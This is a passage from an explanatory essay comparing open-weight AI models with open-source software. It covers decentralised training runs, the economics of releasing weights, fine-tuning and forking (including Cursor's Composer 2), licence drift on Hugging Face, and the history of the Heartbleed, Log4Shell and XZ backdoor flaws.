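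In ordinary training, the machines have to exchange that much data at every step. Each machine holds a copy of the model, processes a different portion of text and works out a gradient, which is a list of how far and in which direction to shift each weight. The machines then average their gradients and use the result to update the weights. They can't start the next step early, because the next gradients depend on the updated weights. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days and the training needs some 235,000 of them, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

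In Benkler's terms, the training text divides easily into modules, but only for one step at a time. The modules are large because even the smallest useful contributor needs a machine or cluster that can hold all or a sizeable part of the model. Integrating the modules is extremely expensive. Benkler's premise about equipment also fails, because contributors supply very little creativity and mainly provide chips and electricity, which cost money every hour.

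### Sending less data, less often

Researchers have reduced the cost of integration a great deal since 2023, when a team at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each trains alone for many steps, known as inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference records everything it has learned in the round.
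4. The participants average these differences and apply the average to the starting weights. This is the outer step, and everyone begins the next round from the result.

With 500 inner steps per round, participants communicate 500 times less often, and the DeepMind team found only a small loss in quality. But the loss grows with the number of participants, because each one's copy of the model drifts towards its own share of the text. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

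Participants can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training the model of that name over the internet. Participants divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of about 146. Each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so a small correction that recurs will eventually be sent.

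Such methods reduce communication but don't let a home computer hold a large model. Pluralis, a company that works on decentralised training, splits the model so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. It has trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters this way through a volunteer network. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training models together. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but Epoch AI, which has none, also expects that bandwidth won't limit the size of such runs any time soon.

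The same research can help the largest companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by a single company across several distant data centres. The second approach may attract companies that can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Those sites would have dedicated fibre-optic links and one owner, so such a run wouldn't show whether volunteers can keep up.

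### The community runs so far

EleutherAI, one of the first community projects, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote the code and assembled the training text together. They got their chips from Google and later from the cloud company CoreWeave and, like the other early projects, didn't train over the internet. Their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, appeared in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, two months before Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion.

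BLOOM, released in July 2022, was much larger. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the project, BigScience, which trained a 176-billion-parameter model on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The French state provided the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, where training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia chips. BLOOM was roughly the size of GPT-3 but came two years later, and Google had already used about seven times as much computing to train PaLM. In both projects, volunteers did most of the work that could be divided into small pieces, and a sponsor supplied the computer.

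Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first well-known large language model pretrained across continents. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, in a run that finished in November 2024. Only approved participants could contribute, and the run used at most 14 machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released four months earlier, took about 630 times as many operations. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter Alibaba model that took a similar amount of computing to train. That is a respectable result for the training method, but the model was hardly useful by the standards of late 2024.

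Nous Research, another company, built a network called Psyche and used it to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Again, only approved participants could join. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first run that had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so that score is no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%.

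Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B. Its developers, the company Covenant AI and the Canadian research institute Mila, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and called the run the largest collaborative one of its kind as of March 2026. Participants could join and leave without approval, so the project had to check their work. Nobody can review changes to billions of weights by reading them, as kernel maintainers do with a patch. A program called a validator therefore tested a sample of the contributions by applying each one and measuring whether the model then predicted text better. It also penalised participants whose contributions improved predictions less on their assigned text than on other text, since they had probably copied somebody else's work. The system also scaled the contributions so that no single one could dominate the average.

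The results were far better than those of earlier internet runs:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Covenant-72B | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 70B (one company, 2023) | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

Covenant-72B came close to Llama 2 in its developers' own tests with about half the training text, but the developers concede that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and Llama 2 was more than two and a half years old by then. They also report that participants spent only 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training. That seems optimistic, since their compression settings imply uploads of about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes at the 110 megabits a second they assume, but a few extra minutes per round would not have made the run impractical.

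Only about 17 participants contributed to each round on average, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone was allowed to join, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a machine that costs several hundred thousand dollars. The project rewarded participants through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor, so they were not volunteers. In Benkler's terms, this is closer to a market than to peer production.

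### How far behind the internet runs are

Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for the largest models. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

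Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen before 2030, because the projects would run out of participants. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which would have been enough to train a leading model in 2023 or 2024. Bitcoin mining machines are worth about $30 billion, and the same sum spent on AI chips would pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which was still frontier scale at the end of 2025. But Bitcoin attracted that investment by paying people, and it's unclear who would pay participants as much to train a model that everyone can download for free.

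If these projects grow, they would make AI harder to regulate, because many proposals rely on governments being able to find the few data centres large enough to train an advanced model. Epoch AI points out that training over the internet limits which models such rules can cover, even if it stays some way behind the frontier.

### What volunteers can do

Volunteers are much more useful outside pretraining. Habibi (2025) notes in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that the cost of pretraining keeps many organisations from contributing new base models, while a far more varied community contributes datasets, training methods and fine-tuned models. A fine-tuning dataset may need only 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which people can write one at a time.

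OpenAssistant is probably the clearest case of peer production in language models. In 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 160,000 messages in 35 languages, playing either the user or the assistant, and rated each other's work. Much as in the Mars project, the tasks took minutes and the ratings made it easy to filter out bad contributions. But people used the data to fine-tune base models that others had paid to train, including Llama.

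Evaluation is also easy to divide among volunteers, since one person can write a test on Polish law and another on organic chemistry. EleutherAI maintains a program that runs hundreds of such tests in a standard way, and Covenant-72B's developers used it for their comparisons. Volunteers can also contribute to tools for running models, such as llama.cpp, as they can to any open-source program.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may suit volunteers better than pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Participants can generate attempts separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which outsiders could join without approval. More than 800 machines contributed, and generating attempts used four times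 as much computing as updating the weights, according to Epoch AI.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model by Alibaba, and improved on it only slightly, so nearly all of its ability came from a company's work. For its next model, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a conventional data centre. Although committed to decentralised training, the company evidently still found a central cluster more practical for its most ambitious work.

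### Public and philanthropic money

A government or a foundation can pay for the data centre. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million for open models. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, runs its research in public on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can propose an experiment, others criticise it before it runs, and failed experiments stay visible. Marin thus applies Benkler's method to the research and relies on a sponsor, Google, to donate the expensive chips.

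Switzerland went further in September 2025 with Apertus, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built it on the state's Alps supercomputer, and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the data. The rule of 6 × *N* × *D* allows a rough comparison with the community runs:

| Model | Who supplied the chips | Operations | Larger model for comparison |
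|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | French state | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, about 7 times as many |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 approved machines | 6 × 10²² | Llama 3.1 405B, about 630 times |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | Grok 4, over 1,000 times |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss state | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, roughly 100 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone with eight B200 chips | 4.8 × 10²³ | Grok 4, over 1,000 times |

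One small country supplied about 13 times as much computing as the largest open training run over the internet, so public money is the more realistic way to keep a fully open model in existence if companies stop publishing theirs. But a state that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to pay again for each generation, and the gap between BLOOM and Apertus in the table suggests that public projects have been losing ground. Apertus is also less useful to an ordinary business than the best Chinese open-weight models, which are free. But researchers can inspect everything that went into Apertus, and no company decides whether it will have a successor.

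### Why companies give weights away and when they stop

Companies still produce almost all the open models that people use for demanding work. Many sell a complementary product, such as Nvidia's chips or a cloud provider's servers, as IBM did when it funded Linux. Habibi also lists reasons for companies to contribute that come from earlier research on software, such as setting a standard, showing technical skill, or joining with other customers to avoid an expensive supplier.

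Companies have voluntarily shared valuable technology before. In the 19th century, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces, though each firm still built its own. The economist Robert Allen called this kind of sharing collective invention. Habibi points out that the firms involved in it were often small and had limited means for research, whereas a few very large companies have led the sharing in AI.

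He examined 86 language models released before 2025 to see which ones developers opened. A model that scored 10 points more on MMLU than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. A model's absolute quality made hardly any difference once he controlled for this lead. For-profit developers were less likely than others to open their models, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies. These are correlations in a small sample, limited to models with published or estimated test scores.

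To explain the pattern, Habibi built a mathematical model of one company that owns a good AI model and competes with a free one. The company also owns a share of all the products that could use AI. Each period it either publishes its model for good or keeps it closed for now and charges other businesses for access. Its choice affects how the quality of the model, *q*, changes:

- If it publishes, the next period's quality is *q* + *ψK* + *φL*. Here *K* is the computing that the company itself puts into using and improving the model, *L* is the computing that everyone else puts in, and *ψ* and *φ* measure how much each contributes to quality.
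- If it keeps the model closed, the next period's quality is only *q* + *ψK*. The company earns fees, but customers who refuse to pay use the free rival and improve that instead.

In Habibi's theory, a company compares the fees it could charge for a closed model with the value of faster improvement in its own products. If its model is behind the free one or only slightly better, customers would pay little for it, so the company gives up little by publishing and gains everyone else's help. If its lead is large, it can charge high fees, so it keeps the model closed. Habibi proves that there is a threshold between the two cases.

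The theory predicts that companies of intermediate size have the strongest reason to publish. A small company has few products of its own to improve, so it prefers the fees. A company that owned nearly all the products would gain little from outsiders, because it would already do most of the work itself. Habibi thinks even the largest technology companies are in the middle group, since AI has uses far beyond their own businesses. The theory also predicts that a company with a large lead would benefit if the open community became less effective, and so might lobby for restrictions, though such a motive wouldn't make its safety arguments wrong.

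Meta's changes of course since 2025 fit the theory reasonably well, because it began charging for a model once it had one it hoped to sell in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot fits the theory badly, because it has few products besides its models and no large business for outsiders to improve, yet it published Kimi K3 when that model led all other open models. Moonshot may have wanted a reputation abroad, or customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server. Habibi's equations include neither motive.

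The most doubtful part of the theory is *φ*, the benefit from everyone else's work. Habibi's evidence for it comes from the first Llama release in February 2023. Over the following weeks, language-model researchers became 40% to 140% more active on GitHub, compared with programmers working on unrelated projects. He checked that the release of GPT-4 in March did not explain the rise. But he warns against strong causal claims, because interest in language models was growing rapidly anyway and he could not see who used Llama. More activity among researchers also doesn't mean Meta's own model got better. If *φ* is small enough, the theory predicts the company will keep its model closed even when it is only slightly better than the free one.

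## Contributing back and splitting off: code and weights compared

In Habibi's theory, a company that publishes a model gets some benefit from everyone else's work, but the theory doesn't cover how that work gets back to the company. In open-source software, the usual route is an upstream contribution, a change that the original project merges for all its users. If a project ignores contributors, they can start a fork, a separate project that begins from a copy of the code.

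### A patch on its way into Linux

Suppose an engineer at a laptop maker finds that a wireless card drops its connection whenever the laptop wakes from sleep. A correction normally gets into the kernel like this:

1. The engineer finds the fault in the card's driver, which restarts the card before its power supply is stable, and adds a line that makes it wait a few milliseconds. Git turns the change into a patch, a short text file that lists the lines removed and added. The engineer explains the change and signs a statement of the right to submit it.
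2. A script that comes with the kernel lists the driver's maintainers. The engineer emails them the patch, with a copy to a public mailing list where anyone can comment. If a reviewer objects that the delay would slow down other cards, the engineer sends a second version.
3. The maintainer adds the patch to a separate copy of the kernel. Automated systems compile it for many kinds of processor and run tests. Another copy, called linux-next, combines the work of all the maintainers almost every working day, so clashes between their changes come to light early.
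4. After each kernel release, Linus Torvalds spends two weeks merging what the maintainers have collected. Seven or eight weekly test versions follow, in which he accepts almost nothing but repairs.
5. He releases the new kernel, and Debian, Red Hat and others ship it to their users. The next version starts from code that already contains the correction.

The laptop maker could keep the patch to itself, but would then have to reapply it to every new kernel release, about five times a year, and rewrite it whenever somebody changed the surrounding code. Once Torvalds merges the patch, developers who change a part of the kernel that the driver uses are expected to update the driver too. Companies therefore contribute mainly to save themselves work.

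### How forks restrain maintainers

Maintainers can reject a patch, but they can't stop anyone from using it, because everyone has the same source code and the same right to change it. If enough contributors are unhappy, they can leave with a complete copy and start a fork. The two projects then duplicate a lot of work, and most disagreements never go that far, but maintainers know that they keep their authority only as long as contributors prefer to stay.

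The GNU Project's compiler, GCC, is the best-known case. By 1997 its maintainers were accepting changes so slowly that a group of developers started a fork called EGCS, which took in new work much faster. In April 1999 the GNU Project gave in and made EGCS the official GCC, so users had a single compiler again. OpenOffice, by contrast, lost many of its contributors for good. They left to found LibreOffice in September 2010, a few months after Oracle took over OpenOffice's sponsor, Sun. Linux distributions switched to the fork, and Oracle gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation the next year.

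Developers also responded with forks to two of the licence changes that companies made to try to stop cloud providers from reselling their software. Eight days after Redis announced its new licence in March 2024, the Linux Foundation, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle, launched Valkey, a fork of the last open version. Customers could switch with few changes to their own programs. Redis offered an open-source licence again in May 2025. HashiCorp, by contrast, kept its restrictive licence for Terraform after opponents started OpenTofu in 2023, but that fork gave an open version to users who needed one.

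### A fine-tune as a small file

Fine-tuning can produce something that looks a lot like a patch. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number, so the result is as big as the original model. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original matrix *W* alone and trains a correction to it:

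*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The correction must have the same shape, but the engineers build it by multiplying two thin matrices. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in *W*. But *BA* can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions. This is often enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task, but less suitable for a large body of new knowledge.

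Llama 2's smallest version has four matrices of this size in each of its 32 layers. Rank-16 corrections to all of them take up about 34 megabytes, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the model. Anyone who already has the model can download the corrections and add them to its weights.

Though small, such a file makes changes across the model, whereas the wireless patch changes only one driver. Each number in *BA* is a sum of 16 products, and nearly all of these sums are nonzero, so adding *BA* slightly shifts almost every weight in the matrix.

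### Why two fine-tunes interfere

Developers can combine fine-tunes of the same base model by adding up their differences from it. If *W*₁ comes from a fine-tune on legal documents and *W*₂ from one on medical records, the simplest merged model is

*W* + (*W*₁ − *W*) + (*W*₂ − *W*).

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model. Training for legal work raises it to 0.54, and training for medical work lowers it to 0.47. Merging the two models by adding both changes to the base gives 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.51. This keeps only a quarter of the legal change and moves the weight in the opposite direction from the medical change. The same thing happens across millions of weights. Changes to different weights can also interfere, because each layer works on the output of the one before it.

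Merging still works surprisingly often, particularly when the tasks are similar. Engineers can scale the differences down, discard the smallest ones, or keep only the changes in the direction with the larger total magnitude. But they have to test the merged model to find out whether it has kept both skills.

Two patches to different files rarely cause this trouble. Git keeps both, and if two patches change the same lines, it reports a conflict for a person to resolve. Patches to separate files can still clash, for example when one renames a function that the other uses, but the compiler usually reports the error. Adding weight differences always produces a model that runs, with no warning about what it has lost.

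### When a new base model appears

A kernel patch can usually move to the next version because most of the surrounding code is still there. A fine-tune can't move in the same way, because *BA* is a correction to particular numbers, and a model trained afresh has different numbers in their place and often a different shape. For example, a correction made for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit its successor, Kimi K3. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, while K3.1 Pro, which is based on K3, has 3 trillion according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

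K3.1 Pro is an easier case because Moonshot made it by training K3 further, so a small correction made for K3 might still work on it. The correction's owner would have to test that. Developers generally keep their data and training methods and run the fine-tuning again, which may take a few hours for a small LoRA or a lot of computing for a heavily adapted model. Like the laptop maker that kept its patch private, they have to maintain their own changes, but they have no maintainer to send them to.

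### The case against true contributions and forks

In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, an electrical engineer and two law professors, argue that open weights don't allow the two practices open-source development depends on, contributing improvements and forking. Contributors can't confidently propose an improvement, they write, unless they can predict how it would affect the model, which requires studying the training data and experimenting with it. A real fork requires full control over the core of the project, which developers who have only the weights lack. They can adjust the existing model, but they can't change its architecture or retrain it on different data. They also can't recover the original data, because training compresses it and permanently loses much of it.

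Apple could build Darwin, the open-source system beneath macOS, from earlier open projects because it had their source code. But even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Meta alone decided what came after Llama 2, and users who found a deep flaw in it had to ask Meta to fix it, much as they would with a closed model.

They are right that weights don't go back upstream. Alibaba doesn't merge thousands of strangers' fine-tunes into Qwen, and it would be foolish to try, because fine-tunes interfere with one another. But their explanation is too strict. Outsiders can measure what a change does to a model without seeing the original data, and a project can accept contributions that nobody has read. The Covenant-72B project did this during training by testing whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions. This was easier because all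 the participants were working on the same model at the same time with a common objective. A fine-tune made months later for someone else's purpose is much harder to merge.

### Composer 2 as a test

The argument about forks has had a harder time since 2024, mainly because of Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared several open models on its own tests and chose Kimi K2.5. The team then trained it in two phases:

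1. In continued pretraining, the model went on predicting text as a base model does, but mostly on code. The bulk of this training used passages of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended them to 256,000, so that the model could handle large projects, and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks followed.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model practised on programming tasks in a simulated copy of Cursor. This changed all of the model's weights, with no low-rank restriction.

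Cursor did far more than a typical fine-tuner. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reported that, according to a Cursor vice president, only about a quarter of the total training compute came from the Kimi base. By that account, which no outsider has confirmed, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into K2.5.

The technical report also bears on the claim that outsiders only adjust what is already there. In Cursor's tests, reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and the share of tasks it solved at least once in many attempts, so the model was apparently solving tasks it could not solve before. Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally, but in that case only the average score would have risen. The team also made a modest addition to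 the architecture by training new layers from scratch that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model run faster.

The team also didn't need Moonshot's data to experiment. It gave versions of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each with identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also did better on the tasks after reinforcement learning. These are a company's own results, but this is the kind of research that Nobel and colleagues thought required the original data.

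Cursor has since produced a second generation, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model started from the same K2.5 weights, followed the same recipe and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. By then Cursor's models were a separate line of development with their own data and direction, which is most of what people mean by a fork.

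A software fork can become independent of the original over time more easily than a model built on someone else's weights. LibreOffice's developers can rewrite any part of the program, one piece at a time, and never need OpenOffice again. Cursor can keep training Kimi K2.5, but it can't remove a document from the original training data or redesign the main architecture without starting over. When K2.5 falls too far behind, Cursor will need a new base model from Moonshot or a competitor, or will have to pay to train its own. As part of SpaceX, it may be able to afford that, but few other Kimi users can.

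### Distillation and fully open data

Distillation avoids the limit on architecture because the new model's design can be entirely different from the old one's. The start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Distillation passes on some of the old model's behaviour, but most of the work remains because the new model normally needs its own pretraining. People also distil closed models, so distillation is not an advantage particular to open weights.

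Fully open models come closest to forkable software. Nobel and colleagues direct their argument at models whose training data is unpublished, and they accept that published data would allow much deeper changes. The chip company Cerebras reused published data in 2023, when it trained its own family of models on the Pile, a large collection of text that EleutherAI had assembled for its models. Outsiders can also start from an intermediate checkpoint of Ai2's Olmo, much as a programmer can return to an earlier version in Git. If they want to change only the last fifth of the training, they don't have to repeat the rest.

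People can also make ordinary upstream contributions to the data, the training code and the documentation. Someone can send Ai2 a better filter for removing duplicate pages, and its engineers can read it, test it and use it for the next Olmo. Users of the current Olmo gain nothing until that model exists, whereas the laptop owners' wireless card will work once they install the next kernel.

Most companies that depend on a model don't need to fork it, because they can replace it. Redis customers who moved to Valkey wanted the same database under different management, whereas a company that falls out with Moonshot can try Qwen or GLM. DoorDash, the American delivery company, told two US House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,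 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Competition between developers therefore partly replaces forking, as long as several of them keep publishing models.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Composer 2 is an exceptional case. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the links their owners had recorded. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Only two of the 18 had children of their own. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that models two or more steps from their base accounted for only 7% of downloads.

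Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar related models are by comparing their labels, such as task, language and licence. They gave more weight to labels that few models share. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each fine-tune independently changed a random 10% of its traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from its sibling in about 19%. The fine-tunes must therefore be changing in similar ways.

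Derived models tend to support fewer languages than their parents and to shift towards English. Their documentation is also thinner. A parent's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. Some of the similarity between siblings may come from the same software filling in their labels. The study compared labels and descriptions rather than weights, so it can't show how differently the models behave.

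Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded links between parent and child models, or some 48,000 cases. The researchers took the 20 most common licences and checked, for each pair, which direction of switching was more frequent. A single ordering of the licences fitted 132 of the 140 pairs, running broadly from restrictive company licences to permissive and copyleft ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence required anyone who passed on a modified version to pass on the terms as well, including limits on use. Yet when the licence changed on descendants of Gemma models, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such limits.

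Laufer and colleagues infer that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear enforcement, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. A fine-tuner can't give away rights that Google has reserved, so a business that trusts the new license label may be unknowingly breaking Google's original terms. Copyleft has held up better in software, partly because copyright holders have gone to court over it. If a model's license conditions disappear within a generation or two of derived models, its developer can hardly rely on them to get improvements back.

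### What reaches the original developer

The family trees show copies branching off from the base model, but developers contribute almost no weights back. Cursor based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and kept it closed, as Kimi's licence allowed. Publishing the weights would have helped Moonshot less than a kernel patch helps Torvalds, because nobody could merge them into the much larger K3.

Companies that build on open weights may not even credit the original model. Git records the author of every change to Linux, but when Cursor announced Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi. An outside developer noticed Kimi's name in an internal label within hours of the launch, and one of Cursor's founders then called the omission "a miss".

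Moonshot did get some money. It said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", but it didn't disclose the terms. Moonshot also sells access to its models directly. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March, about a month after it released K2.5, according to an unconfirmed Chinese press report cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers reportedly offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity.

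Other users send nothing back. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One assistant there handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at more than trivial scale. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees found that neither company had paid or had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Alibaba may learn from such publicity that its model is popular, but not where it failed or how Airbnb improved it.

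A model's developer can use what outsiders learn more easily than the weights they train. Moonshot can read Cursor's technical report and try the same training sequence on its next model. It can also use outsiders' improvements to shared programs such as vLLM. Alibaba, DeepSeek and every closed laboratory can do the same. A developer therefore gets little of the benefit of outsiders' work before its rivals do, which weakens the reason Habibi's theory gives for publishing a strong model.

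## Finding and repairing flaws after release

The industry letter of July 2026 argues that openness made software more secure and may do the same for AI. Programmers often make the claim about software by quoting Eric Raymond, an early advocate of open source, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This means that if enough people read a program, someone will notice each flaw and someone will know how to fix it. Three well-known flaws in open-source software are a good test of this claim, because anyone could have read the code.

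### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

OpenSSL is a code library that programs across a large part of the web use to encrypt connections. In 2011 a German doctoral student wrote an addition that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. The code didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that letter in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

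One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the addition and missed the error, which went out to users in March 2012. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, stayed in public view for two years until a member of Google's security team reported it on 1 April 2014. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*, OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of whom worked on it full-time for the project's foundation, and had received $2,000 in donations the year before. Hardly anyone had the time and the pay to read the public code carefully.

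Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, had a worse flaw for longer. Under some conditions, it treated text it was recording as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. The flaw, called Log4Shell, dated from 2013, and an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it in November 2021. Attackers made nearly a million attempts to use it in the first 72 hours after it became public, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

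Raymond's phrase is therefore misleading about how quickly people find flaws, since these lasted two and eight years. It is more accurate about who finds them. Google and Alibaba used the libraries, and their staff could examine the code without asking permission. Neither case shows that closed code is safer, because closed programs have had flaws just as old, and outsiders can't count the ones that nobody has found.

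### The XZ backdoor

The third flaw was deliberate. XZ is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, and Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone for years. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next spring, other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes without Collin.

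In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, to XZ. XZ's public files include samples of compressed data for testing, some damaged on purpose. Nobody can read such files as text, and Jia Tan hid the malicious code in two of them. The line that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code. On Debian, Fedora and some other systems, the program that handles remote logins loads XZ's library, so the attacker could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

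Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by accident. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had noticed logins using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, then traced the difference to the test files and the altered script. He added that he was not a security researcher. The backdoor had reached only a few, mostly pre-release, versions of Linux.

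Luck played a large part in Freund's discovery of the backdoor, but much less in his diagnosis. Once he was suspicious, he could examine every part of the system without help from its maintainer, Jia Tan, who was the attacker. Jia Tan had hidden the backdoor in the only files in the project that reviewers could not be expected to read, and model weights consist entirely of such files.

### More flaws, few maintainers

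After Heartbleed, 19 companies committed almost $4 million to important open-source projects, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, as OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?* reported. The money reached only some projects, and ten years later Lasse Collin was still maintaining XZ Utils unpaid.

AI may now do some of the code review that too few people do. In January 2026 OpenSSL published fixes for 12 flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. The same month curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports of imaginary ones were taking up too much of its maintainers' time. Genuine reports also create work, since someone has to check them, write the fixes and make sure nothing else breaks.

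Finding more flaws improves security only if the rest of the repair process keeps up, and the public system for rating flaws is also falling behind. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that the US National Vulnerability Database had given no severity score to nearly 65% of the open-source flaws registered in 2025. For those that did get a score, the median wait was 41 days. Sonatype rated the unscored flaws itself and judged 46% high or critical. It sells such ratings, so it has a reason to criticize the free ones, but the delays are on public record.

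### From report to installation

The repair of a serious flaw usually goes through five stages:

1. Someone reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. Freund could not do this, because a maintainer seemed to be involved, so he wrote to Debian and then to a private list for Linux distributors.
2. The maintainers prepare a correction in secret, since a public patch would show attackers where to look.
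3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw an identifier, known as a CVE number. Everyone can then be sure that they mean the same flaw, and scanning programs can search for the affected versions. Red Hat assigned the XZ backdoor CVE-2024-3094.
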